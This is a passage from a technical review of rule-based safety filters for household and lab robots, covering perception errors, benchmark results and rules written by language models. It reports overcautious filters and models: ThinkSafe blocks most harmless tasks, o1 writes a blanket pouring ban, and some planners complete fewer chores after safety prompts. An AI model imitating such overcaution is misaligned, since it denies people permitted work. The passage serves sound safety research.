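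Large rule sets are also hard for people to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) describes XCON, a program that the computer maker DEC used to configure its systems. In seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. It still worked adequately, but it had become so difficult to change that DEC developed a new rule language for its successor.

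Revising half of 6,200 rules in a year means about 60 changes a week, each of which could interfere with other rules. If a household filter with 41 rules changed at the same rate, its engineers would revise about 20 rules a year, which one person could manage. The maintenance burden therefore depends mainly on whether a filter for real homes can stay near 41 rules or accumulates thousands of exceptions, which is hard to predict from the number of objects in the room.

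## How the rules get their facts

A correct rule is no help if the filter has the wrong facts. This rule stops a robot from switching on a microwave with metal inside:

`block switch_on(x) if microwave(x) and inside(y, x) and metal(y)`

To apply a rule, the filter has to find the objects in a camera image, name them, estimate their properties and states, and infer how they relate to each other. A mistake at any of these steps can make one of the rule's predicates false, and the filter then allows an action it should block. For example, if the filter misses an object inside a microwave, it can let the robot turn the microwave on as if it were empty.

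### From camera image to predicate

A rule-based filter has to detect objects before it can check its rules. In *RoboSafe*, a vision-language model lists the visible objects in an image with their names, states and materials, and the rules' predicates test that list. If a plate hides a fork in the microwave, the fork isn't on the list, so a rule against microwaving metal wouldn't apply. The log would still show that the filter checked the rule and found no violation.

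Detectors can also find things that aren't there. *OP3DSG* (2026) presents a program that builds a 3D scene graph, a map of objects and the relations between them. In one bathroom, the program mistook a shower curtain's reflection in the mirror for a real curtain. A rule that keeps hot appliances away from fabric could then block a harmless action.

The next step is naming, and in some filters an object's name determines whether it has a constraint. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for mobile robots that labels every pixel of the camera image and adds the labels to a 3D map. It can then drop anything whose label isn't on a list of obstacles. It puts wider margins around riskier kinds of object, and the barrier function h is the distance to the nearest remaining region. If the program labels a sleeping cat as a cushion,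 and cushions aren't on the list, the filter drops the cat from the map.

The program combines labels from many images to suppress brief errors. An image adds to the stored label's weight if it agrees and subtracts from it if it disagrees, and the label changes only when the weight drops below zero. Persistent errors are therefore slow to correct. If 50 images have supported the wrong label "cushion", about 50 equally reliable images must disagree before the label changes.

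A name can be correct but too vague. "Bowl" is the right word for a metal bowl, but the microwave rule depends on the material. If the filter relies on a table that lists bowls as ceramic, it will let the robot microwave the metal one.

Some properties and states are hard to see. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write predicates for AgentSpec, one predicate, which worked from text, failed to identify a kettle filled with wine as unsafe to heat. Detecting the wine with a camera would be harder, because most kettles are opaque. The robot would have to remember what somebody poured in, and it may not have seen that happen.

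The last step is to infer relations between objects. In an example from *Edge-Centric Relational Reasoning for 3D Scene Graph Prediction* (2025), an older program reported no relation between a plant and the cabinet it was standing on. If a program made the same error with a plant on top of a stereo, a rule against watering plants on stereos would not trigger.

Even if all four steps work, a hazard may be outside the camera's view. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains VLMs to judge a proposed action from an image, and acknowledges that its system can miss a lit stove that is out of frame. A robot could remember the stove from earlier images, but that memory would be wrong if someone had lit the stove since.

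These failures trigger no warning because a predicate can only be true or false, and the filter treats "not seen" as false. One remedy is to require evidence of safety, for example by allowing the robot to switch on the microwave only after it has looked inside and found no metal. Like an allow-list, this prevents some misses but causes more false alarms.

### How errors add up

Suppose each fact is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another no more or less likely. The chance that all n facts are right is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten facts and 37% for a hundred.

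Many wrong facts don't change the verdict, but the microwave rule catches a real case only if all three of its predicates are correctly marked as true. It would catch 97% of real cases if each predicate were 99% accurate, and 73% if each were 90% accurate. Exceptions meant to make a rule more precise can make it less reliable in use, because they add predicates that can be wrong. The kettle rule with all its exceptions has seven predicates, which would all be right 93% of the time at 99% accuracy and 48% of the time at 90%.

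False alarms add up with the number of checks. Testing one relation in a room with 50 objects takes 2,450 checks. If each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the scene is:

`1 − 0.999²⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91`

To bring that down to 5%, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 48,000 times.

Real errors are correlated. If the filter mislabels a chopping board as a laptop, every check that involves the board can go wrong at once, and glare from a window can cause errors across half the image. When errors cluster like this, the average stays at 2.45 false alarms per scene, but fewer scenes contain any, and those that do contain more.

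### Checking only the relevant objects

Checking only the pairs that include the mug in the robot's hand saves time, and it also avoids most of these false alarms. With the same 0.1% rate and the same assumption of independence, the chances are:

| Checks | Number | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of 50 objects, one relation | 2,450 | 91% |
| The mug and each other object, five relations | 245 | 22% |
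| The mug and each other object, one relation | 49 | 5% |

Even with a 5% false alarm rate, a robot that performs 20 such actions during a chore has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

The filter could cut the number further by ignoring objects that seem irrelevant, but this is riskier. Choi and colleagues give the example of plants on a windowsill with a power strip directly below. If someone asks the robot to water the plants, a filter that considers only the plants and the watering can will miss the power strip. It would be safer to select objects by position and check everything the water could reach.

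Cropping the image to the relevant objects can also make VLMs less accurate. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), cropping reduced their accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on questions about single objects and by 22.8 points on questions about relations between objects. On spatial questions, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 30.5%. The crop keeps the objects but removes much of the information about how they are arranged. A filter can restrict its checks without cropping. Lu and colleagues found that marking the relevant objects helps a VLM.

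### Accuracy in cluttered rooms

An accuracy of 99% is optimistic for many household facts. Oberacker, Deitersen and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, built scene graphs of two cluttered apartments from existing datasets. A small VLM, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, proposed properties such as colour and material. A language model then added more abstract facts, such as an object's affordances (what someone can do with it). People checked the results:

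| Type of fact | Correct |
|---|---|
| What can handle or move the object | 73.1% |
| Material | 60.2% |
| Colour | 57.0% |
| Affordance | 16.3% |

These figures leave out naming errors because the researchers counted every object's name as correct. If the 60% accuracy for material also held for metal objects, the microwave rule would miss about four in ten of them, even if every other fact were correct. A larger model would probably do better, but reaching 99% would take a very large improvement.

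Oberacker and colleagues considered the 3D map of the room more accurate than the VLM for spatial relations, so they didn't ask the VLM about them. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber and colleagues, 2026) tested how well VLMs infer such relations from an image alone. Each simulated scene had up to seven objects on or around a table, including two bowls, a plate and a stove. The models had to state how the objects were arranged, using eight relations such as "left of", "on top of" and "inside".

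The researchers compared the answers with the true arrangement and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's statements that are correct with the share of true relations it finds. A perfect score is 1. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.567 with a fixed camera and 0.377 with a camera on the robot's wrist. Its answers nearly always included the right kinds of relation, but often applied them to the wrong objects. Some models also reversed relations, which would turn a mug above a laptop into a laptop above a mug.

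These scores may understate what the models can do, because the images were only 128 pixels wide and the researchers defined left, right, front and behind by the simulator's axes instead of the camera's view. But the choice of axes doesn't affect "on top of" and "inside", which safety rules about spills and microwaves depend on, and the models did worse on those. Averaged over all the models, the F1 score was 0.278 for "left of", 0.196 for "on top of" and 0.191 for "inside".

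Seven objects is far fewer than in a real room. Wang, Xue and Gao (2025), in *InfiniBench*, generated videos of synthetic rooms with 5 to 50 objects and found that VLMs' accuracy fell markedly as the number rose. They suspect that the models counted the same object again when it reappeared in the video. In a separate test, they varied only the number of objects irrelevant to the question. These are the scores out of 100 with few irrelevant objects and with many:

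| Model | Estimating sizes and distances | Counting objects | Order in which objects appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 → 66.4 | 70.6 → 66.9 | 87.9 → 56.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 → 41.3 | 57.3 → 54.1 | 47.8 → 26.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.4 → 47.8 | 53.0 → 52.1 | 79.8 → 47.0 |

The paper describes the effect of irrelevant objects as slight, which is fair for the first two tasks, but the scores for order fell by 21 to 33 points. Clutter may therefore be a particular problem for a filter that has to track objects over time. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may perform better.

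The camera's position also affected counting. GPT-5 scored 55.5 with the camera 1 metre above the floor and 69.1 with a bird's-eye view from 2.5 metres. A fixed camera near the ceiling might help a home robot, although it couldn't see inside a microwave.

Crowded rooms also tend to contain several objects of the same kind. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested how well six models could locate an object from a description. All six were 3.6 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate when the image contained several objects of a kind mentioned in the description. Descriptions with more relations were much harder for some models. DeepSeek-VL2's accuracy fell from 41.1% with no relations to 11.1% with three, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%.

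A model can also detect every property but attach it to the wrong object. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), which tests VLMs on scenes with 10 to 20 objects, gives the example of a red cube and a blue sphere described as a blue cube and a red sphere. With two mugs on a desk, the same error could make the filter treat the full one as empty.

Published results on scene graphs may not show how often a program reports false relations. *MA3DSG* (2026) notes that earlier research mainly reported recall, the share of true relations that a program finds. A program can raise its recall by proposing many relations, including false ones. In a safety filter, each false relation could trigger a rule.

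### Tests that leave out perception

Many tests of rule-based filters skip all of these steps. AgentSpec's household tests, the Safety Chip's simulated tests, and the CAPSafe and CSF benchmarks all supplied facts about objects as text or data, so none required recognising an object, such as a laptop, in an image.

Giving the filter perfect facts is a reasonable way to test its rules, because camera errors can't cause a failure. But a perfect score shows only that the filter works when its facts are perfect. If the same rules relied on a camera, they would miss more hazards and raise more false alarms.

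*RoboSafe* uses a VLM to read images, but most of the images come from a simulator. In one example, the instruction tells the robot to put a fork in the microwave and turn it on, so the filter learns about the fork from the instruction. It would be harder to detect a fork that was already inside when someone asked the robot to turn on the microwave. The researchers also tested the filter on a real arm in two staged tasks, where it stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below.

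### A humanoid that used its own camera

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test in which the filter's constraints came from a camera on the robot. A Unitree G1 humanoid stood in front of two electrical switches on a wall. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled its arms and had to operate one switch with a rigid tool on the robot's right wrist. The filter used barrier functions to keep the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and the wall. An earlier filter for the G1, by Chen and colleagues, took its obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset.

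While the robot stood still, a camera on its head recorded about 900 colour and depth images. A person marked the switch cabinets, their handles and two areas of wall in the images. The program fitted a flat surface to the depth points on the front of each cabinet and placed a box of preset size around the cabinet. It moved the front of the box 2 cm towards the robot so that the handle would fit inside.

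The operator then chose the target switch, and the program removed its box so the tool could reach the switch. Three boxes remained, one for the other switch and two for the wall. The filter checked the tool's eight corners against each box, at both the measured and commanded positions of the arm, which gave 48 constraints.

People therefore detected and named the objects and chose the size of the cabinet boxes, while the camera mainly supplied positions and angles. This made perception much easier than it would be in a home, where nobody would mark every mug and laptop before the robot started work.

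The test used two switches that carried no current. In each of 12 rounds, the operator tried to use the target switch and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other one. The robot never touched the wrong switch. It operated the correct one in 10 rounds, and in the other two the operator couldn't reach it from where the robot was standing. In 11 rounds, the filter made the arm retreat when it came too close to the wrong switch.

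The smallest measured gap was 49.04 mm, just under the required 50 mm, because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands. This was the distance between the tool and the box that represents the cabinet in the program's model. It shows that the filter enforced the model accurately, but not how closely the box matched the real cabinet.

The longest failure happened when the tool moved past the edge of the box around the wrong switch. The filter's geometry check failed there, so it couldn't calculate any constraints and held the arm still. Since the arm wasn't moving, the geometry didn't change, and the arm stayed frozen for 61 seconds until the operator requested a manual return. Holding still was the cautious response to missing facts, but the filter had no time limit or other way to recover. Of its 158 holds, 148 lasted no more than two control cycles, or about 0.04 seconds.

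The researchers also ran a simulation in which the robot pressed a button with its finger and the filter had the exact geometry. With the full version of the filter, the robot completed all nine runs safely and the filter never held the arm. Without a filter, five of nine runs were safe. Liu, Hou and colleagues suggest that the holds may have occurred only on hardware because the robot had to estimate the geometry and its arm lagged, although the tasks and tools also differed.

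They then moved the simulated button panel without updating the filter's map. After a 3 cm shift, the robot still pressed the button. After a 5-degree rotation, it failed to press the button but touched nothing it shouldn't have. On the real robot, the map stayed fixed for all six rounds at each standing position, which worked because nobody moved the switches. In a home, the filter would have to update its map whenever someone moved an object such as a mug.

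## What hand-written rules miss in tests

Even when all of a filter's information is correct, it misses any hazard its rules don't cover. Three research groups have tested AgentSpec, the rule language with triggers, checks and responses, on household tasks from the same benchmark. In one test the robot completed no hazardous tasks, and in another it completed about two thirds of them.

### Three tests of the same filter

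SafeAgentBench is a 2024 benchmark of simulated household tasks. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and covers 10 types of hazard. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes three kinds of task. Detailed tasks spell out the dangerous act, such as placing bread on the stove and turning it on. Abstract tasks describe the act more vaguely, and long-horizon tasks include a risky step in a longer plan.

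Wang and colleagues introduced AgentSpec and tested it on 250 hazardous cases. Without rules, the robot completed 78.57% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things, 68.75% of those that damaged property and 15% of those that risked an electric shock. With the rules, it completed none of the hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

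Some of those zeros mean little, because the planner often failed at hazardous tasks even without rules. It completed none of the tasks in the "liquid and spill damage" category and an average of about 38% across all ten categories.

In December 2025, *RoboSafe* compared its own filter with AgentSpec on detailed hazardous tasks, using three planners built on GPT-4o. On average, AgentSpec correctly refused 25.3% of the instructions, and the robot still carried out 66.2%. A refusal counted as correct only if the filter also gave the right reason.

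*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded 100 runs of a simulated robot attempting SafeAgentBench tasks. People labelled 52 of the runs unsafe. AgentSpec rules written by experts flagged 17 of those and missed the other 35, with no false alarms on the 48 safe runs.

| Test | Result on hazards | Result on safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0% completed | Completion fell by 4.4 points |
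| *RoboSafe* | 66.2% completed | Completion fell by 5.0 points |
| Ma and colleagues | 67.3% of unsafe runs missed | No false alarms |

The three tests roughly agree about safe tasks and disagree completely about hazards.

### Which rules each test used

Wang and colleagues wrote their 12 rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks, so the 0% doesn't show how many hazards the same rules would catch in an unfamiliar home.

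The paper mentions developing rules on a tenth of the risky cases and testing them on the rest, to avoid fitting the rules too closely to the test. It details such a split only for rules that a language model wrote. For the hand-written rules, it counts all 250 cases as covered.

*RoboSafe* describes AgentSpec's rule language as "crafted by human" but doesn't list the rules used in its tests. A comparison with Wang's test suggests that they weren't the original 12 or weren't working as intended. In Wang's test, the pouring rule alone stopped 96 of 250 cases, or 38%. If the *RoboSafe* tests used that rule on a similar mix of tasks, it alone should have refused more instructions than the whole rule set did.

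The rules may have been narrower, or they may not have triggered. The share of hazardous tasks that got past AgentSpec ranged from 61.3% with the Reflexion planner to 73.7% with ProgPrompt, which writes its plan as a program. A fixed rule treats the same action the same way every time, so the planners must have proposed different actions or described them differently. Naming matters because each AgentSpec rule is triggered by a particular event. For example, `pour` and `emptyLiquid` are separate events, so a rule triggered by `pour` won't check `emptyLiquid`.

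The planners in the *RoboSafe* test were also more capable than those in Wang's test. Without a filter, they completed 84.1% of the hazardous tasks, so the rules had more to stop. This made the test harder, but it doesn't explain why the rules stopped so little.

Ma and colleagues defined hazards differently, labelling a run unsafe if the robot approached a danger zone without precautions, handled a fragile object too forcefully, carried liquid near electronics or ignored the risk of a collision. A rule against pouring water onto a laptop doesn't cover carrying a full mug past one. The rules caught about a third of the unsafe runs, which may be a fairer estimate of how well rules handle hazards that the people who wrote them didn't have in mind. With only 52 unsafe runs, though, the true figure could plausibly be from about 22% to 46%.

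In the same paper, a program revised the expert rules by recombining a fixed library of predicates, guided by the labelled runs. Misses fell from 35 to 3, but the revised rules also raised four false alarms. This suggests that the filter could already test for nearly everything that separated the safe runs from the unsafe ones, but lacked rules that used those tests. The improvement is probably somewhat inflated. The counts cover all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, which suggests that the researchers tested the revised rules partly on runs the program had learned from.

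Expert rules can also be too strict. For an agent that writes and runs code, they missed only one unsafe run but raised 31 false alarms.

Each group had a stake in its result, since Wang and colleagues were presenting AgentSpec and the other two groups were presenting work meant to improve on it. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that hand-written rules work very well on hazards that the people who wrote them have studied, and poorly on the rest. Wang and colleagues published their rules, so another group could check this by running them unchanged on hazards from a different source.

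### Misses against false alarms

The *RoboSafe* comparison included three other filters. ThinkSafe has a model judge each action before the robot takes it. Poex adds safety rules to the planner's instructions. GuardAgent was designed for software agents, and the researchers gave it eight household examples to work from. These are the averages over the three planners:

| Filter | Hazardous tasks correctly refused | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
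|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 25.3% | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| Poex | 11.1% | 74.9% | 39.1% |
| GuardAgent | 33.0% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 86.7% | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 89.9% | 4.8% | 89.0% |

AgentSpec rarely interferes with harmless tasks but lets most hazards through, while ThinkSafe stops nearly all hazards but also blocks about three quarters of harmless tasks. Poex does badly at both stopping hazards and allowing harmless tasks, so a filter that blocks many safe tasks isn't necessarily better at stopping hazards.

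False alarms matter more in a home than these percentages suggest, because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose an owner gives a robot 1,000 tasks, 10 of them hazardous. At the rates in the table, the robot would carry out about seven of the hazardous tasks with AgentSpec and about one with ThinkSafe. But ThinkSafe would also prevent about 714 safe tasks that the unfiltered robot would have completed, compared with 50 for AgentSpec. ThinkSafe would therefore prevent more than 100 additional safe tasks for each additional hazardous task it stopped. That might be worthwhile if every hazard were as serious as a house fire, but most owners would soon switch the filter off.

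RoboSafe, which uses a VLM to write checks for the current situation, did well on both measures. Its starting knowledge came from eight examples in the same benchmark, so it had some information about the hazards beforehand. Even so, the result shows that a low false alarm rate is possible without a high miss rate.

Many of the hazards in this part of the test were obvious from the instruction alone, as with the fork in the microwave. The researchers call the hazards contextual, but their examples include instructions to pour water on a laptop that is turned on and on an alarm clock. A rule about liquids and electronics would cover both cases however many other objects were nearby, so crowded rooms don't explain AgentSpec's failures here.

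### When the hazard is a missing step

The same researchers tested long-horizon tasks, where the robot had to follow safety rules about the order of its actions. In one task, the robot turns on a stove and then picks up a knife to slice an apple, and the danger is that the stove stays on. A plan counted as safe only if it met every timing requirement.

| Filter | Safe plans | Safe plans carried out |
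|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| GuardAgent | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AgentSpec | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Poex | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| RoboSafe | 36.7% | 32.0% |

AgentSpec made almost no difference to the plans. Each planner's scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each was tested on 50 tasks. The difference between 10.0% and 9.3% would then be one task out of 150.

Blocking actions can't help much on this test, because the plan is missing a step. ThinkSafe made things worse by blocking harmless steps, which ended the task. RoboSafe could insert the missing step and have the robot continue, but nearly two thirds of its plans still failed.

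The *RoboSafe* paper blames static rules for AgentSpec's result. That is true of the rules the researchers ran, whatever they were, but AgentSpec can express at least some of what was missing. A rule for the stove might look like this:

```
rule @stove_off_at_end
trigger agent_finish
check stove_is_on
enforce invoke_action(turn_off, stove)
end
```

When the planner tries to finish, the filter checks the stove and switches it off. This wouldn't satisfy a requirement to turn the stove off within two steps of it going on, because the filter would need to count those steps. An AgentSpec predicate could do this, since it can read the record of past actions, but somebody would have to write one for every such requirement.

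### A test on photographs

HomeSafe-Bench is closer to the crowded rooms discussed earlier. Lu and colleagues built it from photographs of real interiors because images generated from scratch tended to have distorted proportions or unrealistic layouts. They used an image editor to add something that makes an ordinary instruction dangerous, such as a metal bowl in a microwave. In a safe version, the bowl might be ceramic. After people checked the results, the benchmark had 512 unsafe scenes and 272 safe ones.

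The filter takes an image and an instruction and predicts whether following the instruction would be hazardous. Lu and colleagues ran AgentSpec on the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and it identified 66.67% of the unsafe scenes. Without a filter, the VLM identified 67.58%. Taken at face value, these results mean the rules didn't help in realistic rooms.

The paper's AgentSpec result isn't a clean test of hand-written rules. The appendix describes AgentSpec in one sentence and doesn't list any rules. It also gives a single prompt for all the methods, and that prompt asks a vision-language model to look at the scene and judge whether the action is safe. The model seems to have either made the final judgement or supplied all the facts behind it.

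The scores point the same way. On other benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used, AgentSpec also stayed close to the VLM:

| Benchmark | Risks found: AgentSpec | Risks found: VLM alone | False alarms: AgentSpec | False alarms: VLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeSafe-Bench | 66.67% | 67.58% | 28.41% | 32.62% |
| SafeAgentBench | 61.90% | 63.49% | 42.24% | 43.68% |
| MSSBench | 50.00% | 52.63% | 25.00% | 27.11% |

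On SafeAgentBench, the AgentSpec that Lu and colleagues ran flagged 42% of safe cases as dangerous. In the *RoboSafe* test on the same benchmark, AgentSpec lowered the robot's score on safe tasks by only 5 points, and in Ma's test it raised no false alarms. A short list of written rules seldom flags a safe action, whereas VLMs often do. These papers use the name AgentSpec for systems that behave very differently.

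Identifying a scene as unsafe is also easier than explaining why. Lu and colleagues used a larger model to check whether each explanation matched the true hazard on the objects, their state and the type of danger. AgentSpec's explanations matched in 36.67% of the unsafe scenes. It flagged another 30%, but its explanations for those apparently identified the wrong hazard or were too vague. A filter that stops a robot for the wrong reason still prevents that accident, but it gives the planner no useful information about what to change.

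### Fixed rules against a learned model of risk

*Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (Huang, Pan and Ye, 2025) compares temporal rules with a model that learns which combinations are dangerous. The program represents a scene as a graph with a node for each object or person and a link between each pair. A language model rates how dangerous each pair is, giving a high rating to a baby and a kettle, for example. The program multiplies the rating by a measure of closeness, so the score rises as the baby gets nearer to the kettle. A neural network called Graphormer then learns to pick out the dangerous links.

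The researchers used 120 simulated rooms and held back 15 for testing. Only about 1% of the links were hazardous. At the sensitivity they chose, the network found 91.39% of the hazardous links, but only 29.27% of its warnings were correct.

That false alarm rate would be a problem in a crowded room. A room with 50 objects has 1,225 pairs if order doesn't matter. If 1% were dangerous, the network would find about 11 of the 12 dangerous pairs and raise around 27 false alarms. The learned model removes the need to write rules about pairs, but it still has to check many more pairs as objects are added.

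The study gives no score for rules on this test. It states only that no rule set covers every indoor hazard and that writing one is infeasible, a claim that a test should examine.

Their second experiment does include rules. A language model planned five chores in 20 simulated kitchens, with dangers such as a child near a knife. The researchers wrote the temporal rules to detect every hazard in the experiment, so the rules noticed all of them. Graphormer did too. The difference came afterwards:

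| Chore | Hazards handled: rules | Hazards handled: Graphormer | Chores completed: rules | Chores completed: Graphormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Intermediate | 80% | 95% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Complex | 40% | 95% | 60% | 92.5% |

Both systems noticed every hazard, so these figures measure how the planner responded to warnings, not how many hazards each system can detect. Graphormer warns the planner in ordinary language, for example that a child is standing close to a knife, and the planner then adds steps to move the child to a safe place and put the knife away. Huang and colleagues don't give the wording of the rules' warnings. If those were terse, adding a clearer sentence to each rule might have removed much of the difference between the systems.

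The experiment is still useful evidence that detecting a hazard does not ensure that the planner will deal with it. On the complex chore, cooking a meal, the rules detected the danger every time, but the planner dealt with it less than half the time. A filter that blocks the next action until the child is safe would depend less on the planner's response.

Huang and colleagues also timed both systems. Checking one rule took 0.0002 seconds, and running Graphormer took about 1.2 seconds, including loading the model from disk. They argue that a real home would need thousands of rules, but if checking time rises in proportion to the number of rules, the rule checker would need about 6,000 rules to be as slow as Graphormer.

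### Hazards that come from relations

Some objects are dangerous only because of what they are on, in or next to. *SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates these cases in 248 simulated household tasks, with hazards from three relations: support (72 tasks), containment (86) and proximity (90). For example, a vase on top of a box may fall if a robot moves the box, so the robot has to take the vase off first. Another 259 control tasks have the same format but lack the hazard that the relation creates.

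The benchmark tests VLMs as planners with no safety filter. Seven models took part, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the averages over all seven for tasks they completed without breaking a safety condition:

| Relation | With the relational hazard | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 39% | 84% |
| Containment | 19% | 38% |
| Proximity | 29% | 97% |

The models completed 70% of the tasks with support hazards but only 39% safely, so they did something dangerous in nearly half of the tasks they completed. Relations between objects don't explain every failure, though. GPT-5.4 safely completed 34% of the containment tasks but only 3% of their controls, which contain other hazards.

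Longer safety instructions didn't reliably fix the problem. Yang and colleagues tried two stronger prompts on the support tasks. The first gave safety tips for the scenario, and the second also told the model to turn those tips into actions. Some models became safer, and some completed fewer tasks because they acted more cautiously or added steps.

These results show why someone might want a filter, but they don't show whether written rules would be good enough. The way the benchmark is scored offers a hint. Each safety condition comes with a risky action, and a program checks every step against this requirement:

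`if the next action is the risky action for condition g, then g must already hold`

The program that counts violations works like a rule-based safety filter, except that it records a violation instead of blocking the action. With the same conditions and the simulator's facts, a filter could have stopped every violation of this kind that the program counted. So rules can express hazards that depend on support, containment and proximity, but writing all the rules is again difficult. The researchers used GPT-5 to draft safety tips, turned these into formal conditions for particular scenarios and had people review the scenarios. They acknowledge that the scores depend on how complete the conditions are.

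A general rule for a home would have to do without that preparation. The obvious one for support is:

`block move(x) if on_top_of(y, x)`

It protects the vase, and it also stops the robot from carrying a tray of cups.

### Five causes of gaps

The failures in these tests, and the ones that are easy to predict from the rules, have five main causes:

| Cause | Example | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
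| Unlisted object | A rule that names laptops allows water on an alarm clock | A property, such as "electronic" |
| Unlisted state | A rule about where to put candles doesn't check whether the candle is lit | A predicate for the state |
| Relation | A rule against pouring on electronics allows a full mug to pass close by | A relation, such as "near" |
| Order | The robot slices an apple and leaves the stove on | A temporal rule |
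| Missing exception | A rule against moving an object with things on top stops the robot from carrying a tray | An exception for trays |

The candle example is a real failure from Wang's paper. A language model wrote the rule, but a person could easily make the same mistake. The first four causes mostly produce misses. A missing exception usually produces a false alarm, though in an allow-list it can cause a miss.

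Some repairs are easier than others. Replacing "laptop" with "electronic" takes a minute. Adding "near" requires choosing a distance and having reliable spatial facts. A temporal rule requires a reliable memory of what the robot has done. An exception can create a new gap, as with the kettle, since a tray with a lit candle on it may not be safe to carry.

None of the studies sorts its misses by cause, so it is unclear which cause matters most. Ma and colleagues could probably do this for their 35 missed runs. If most involved unlisted objects, better property-level rules would fix them with little work. If most involved relations, people would need to write more rules about pairs of objects, and there would be more reason to worry about crowded rooms.

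### Nobody has measured the effect of more objects

Lu and colleagues argue that rule-based filters break down in scenes with many objects, but no published study appears to have tested whether the number of objects causes the failures. To test this, researchers would have to keep a set of rules fixed, add objects to the scene, and count the misses and false alarms.

The closest experiments add clutter but test the robot's control model without a rule filter. In *RoboPRO* (2026), extra objects substantially increased collisions for every model tested. The collision rate rose to 0.45 for π0, 0.39 for X-VLA and 0.32 for π0.5. Most of the added danger came from objects in the arm's path that were unrelated to the task, such as a bottle the robot knocked over while moving something else. *Distracted Robot* (2025) varies the clutter more systematically, placing 1 to 12 irrelevant objects around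 the robot and grouping the scenes by how cluttered they are.

The same approach would work for a filter. If the filter has perfect facts about the scene, adding harmless objects can't make a rule like the one for the desk miss a hazard, because the mug is still above the laptop. If the filter then misses more hazards when it gets its facts from a camera, the extra misses would come from perception. Researchers could then add objects that create new hazards, chosen by people who hadn't seen the rules, to measure how quickly coverage falls.

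## Having a language model write or choose the rules

Hand-written rules do well on hazards their authors have studied and poorly on the rest. Some researchers therefore keep the rules explicit but have a language model write them. The model can do this before deployment, when the robot enters a room, or just before each action. Rules written later can fit the scene more closely, but people have less chance to check them.

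### Writing AgentSpec rules with o1

Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's household rules by hand and also had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, write a set. The researchers first summarised the benchmark's hazards themselves in ten sentences, such as "Do not place objects that cannot be heated on a stove burner". They gave o1 a description of the robot and its actions, three sample rules with their code, and 25 hazardous tasks as examples. The model produced ten rules, each with a predicate, a Python function that returns "true" if the proposed action is dangerous. The researchers then tested the rules on the other 225 hazardous tasks.

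The paper reports the result inconsistently. It reports that the rules stopped 95.56% of hazardous tasks, a measure normally called recall, but then gives recall as 70.96%. It also calls the 95.56% figure precision, which is the share of blocked tasks that were hazardous.

The arithmetic suggests that the paper swapped the two labels. Stopping 215 of 225 tasks gives 95.56%, while no whole number of tasks out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the rules also blocked 88 safe tasks, their precision would be:

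`215 / (215 + 88) = 70.96%`

On this reading, o1's rules missed 10 hazards and raised 88 false alarms. This is an inference from the numbers, but Wang and colleagues interpret the 70.96% as a sign of missed hazards.

Both kinds of error appear among the faults they describe, which include rules for self-driving cars and for programs that write code:

| What the rule was for | What o1 wrote | Result |
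|---|---|---|
| Pouring liquids safely | A ban on all pouring | The robot can't water a plant |
| Not misplacing a lighted candle | A rule with no check that the robot is picking up a lighted candle | Misses |
| Avoiding collisions | A sudden stop for any obstacle within 5 metres | Needlessly harsh braking |
| Staying under 30 km/h in fog or rain | A limit that applies only in the fast lane | Speeding in other lanes |
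| Protecting critical configuration files | A list of the files named in the examples | Other critical files stay unprotected |

The ban on pouring follows a vague request too literally. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements, which would give part of the work back to people. o1 wrote the rules before deployment, so an inspector could spot the ban quickly. The candle fault is harder to find because it is in the code behind the predicate, and the rule itself looks reasonable.

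### Translating laboratory manuals

Laboratories already have written safety rules, so a model there only has to translate them. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and added paraphrases to make 812 examples. They used these to train a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to convert a rule into six fields. Their example is a warning for hydrochloric acid not to mix it with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach:

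| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination doesn't already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

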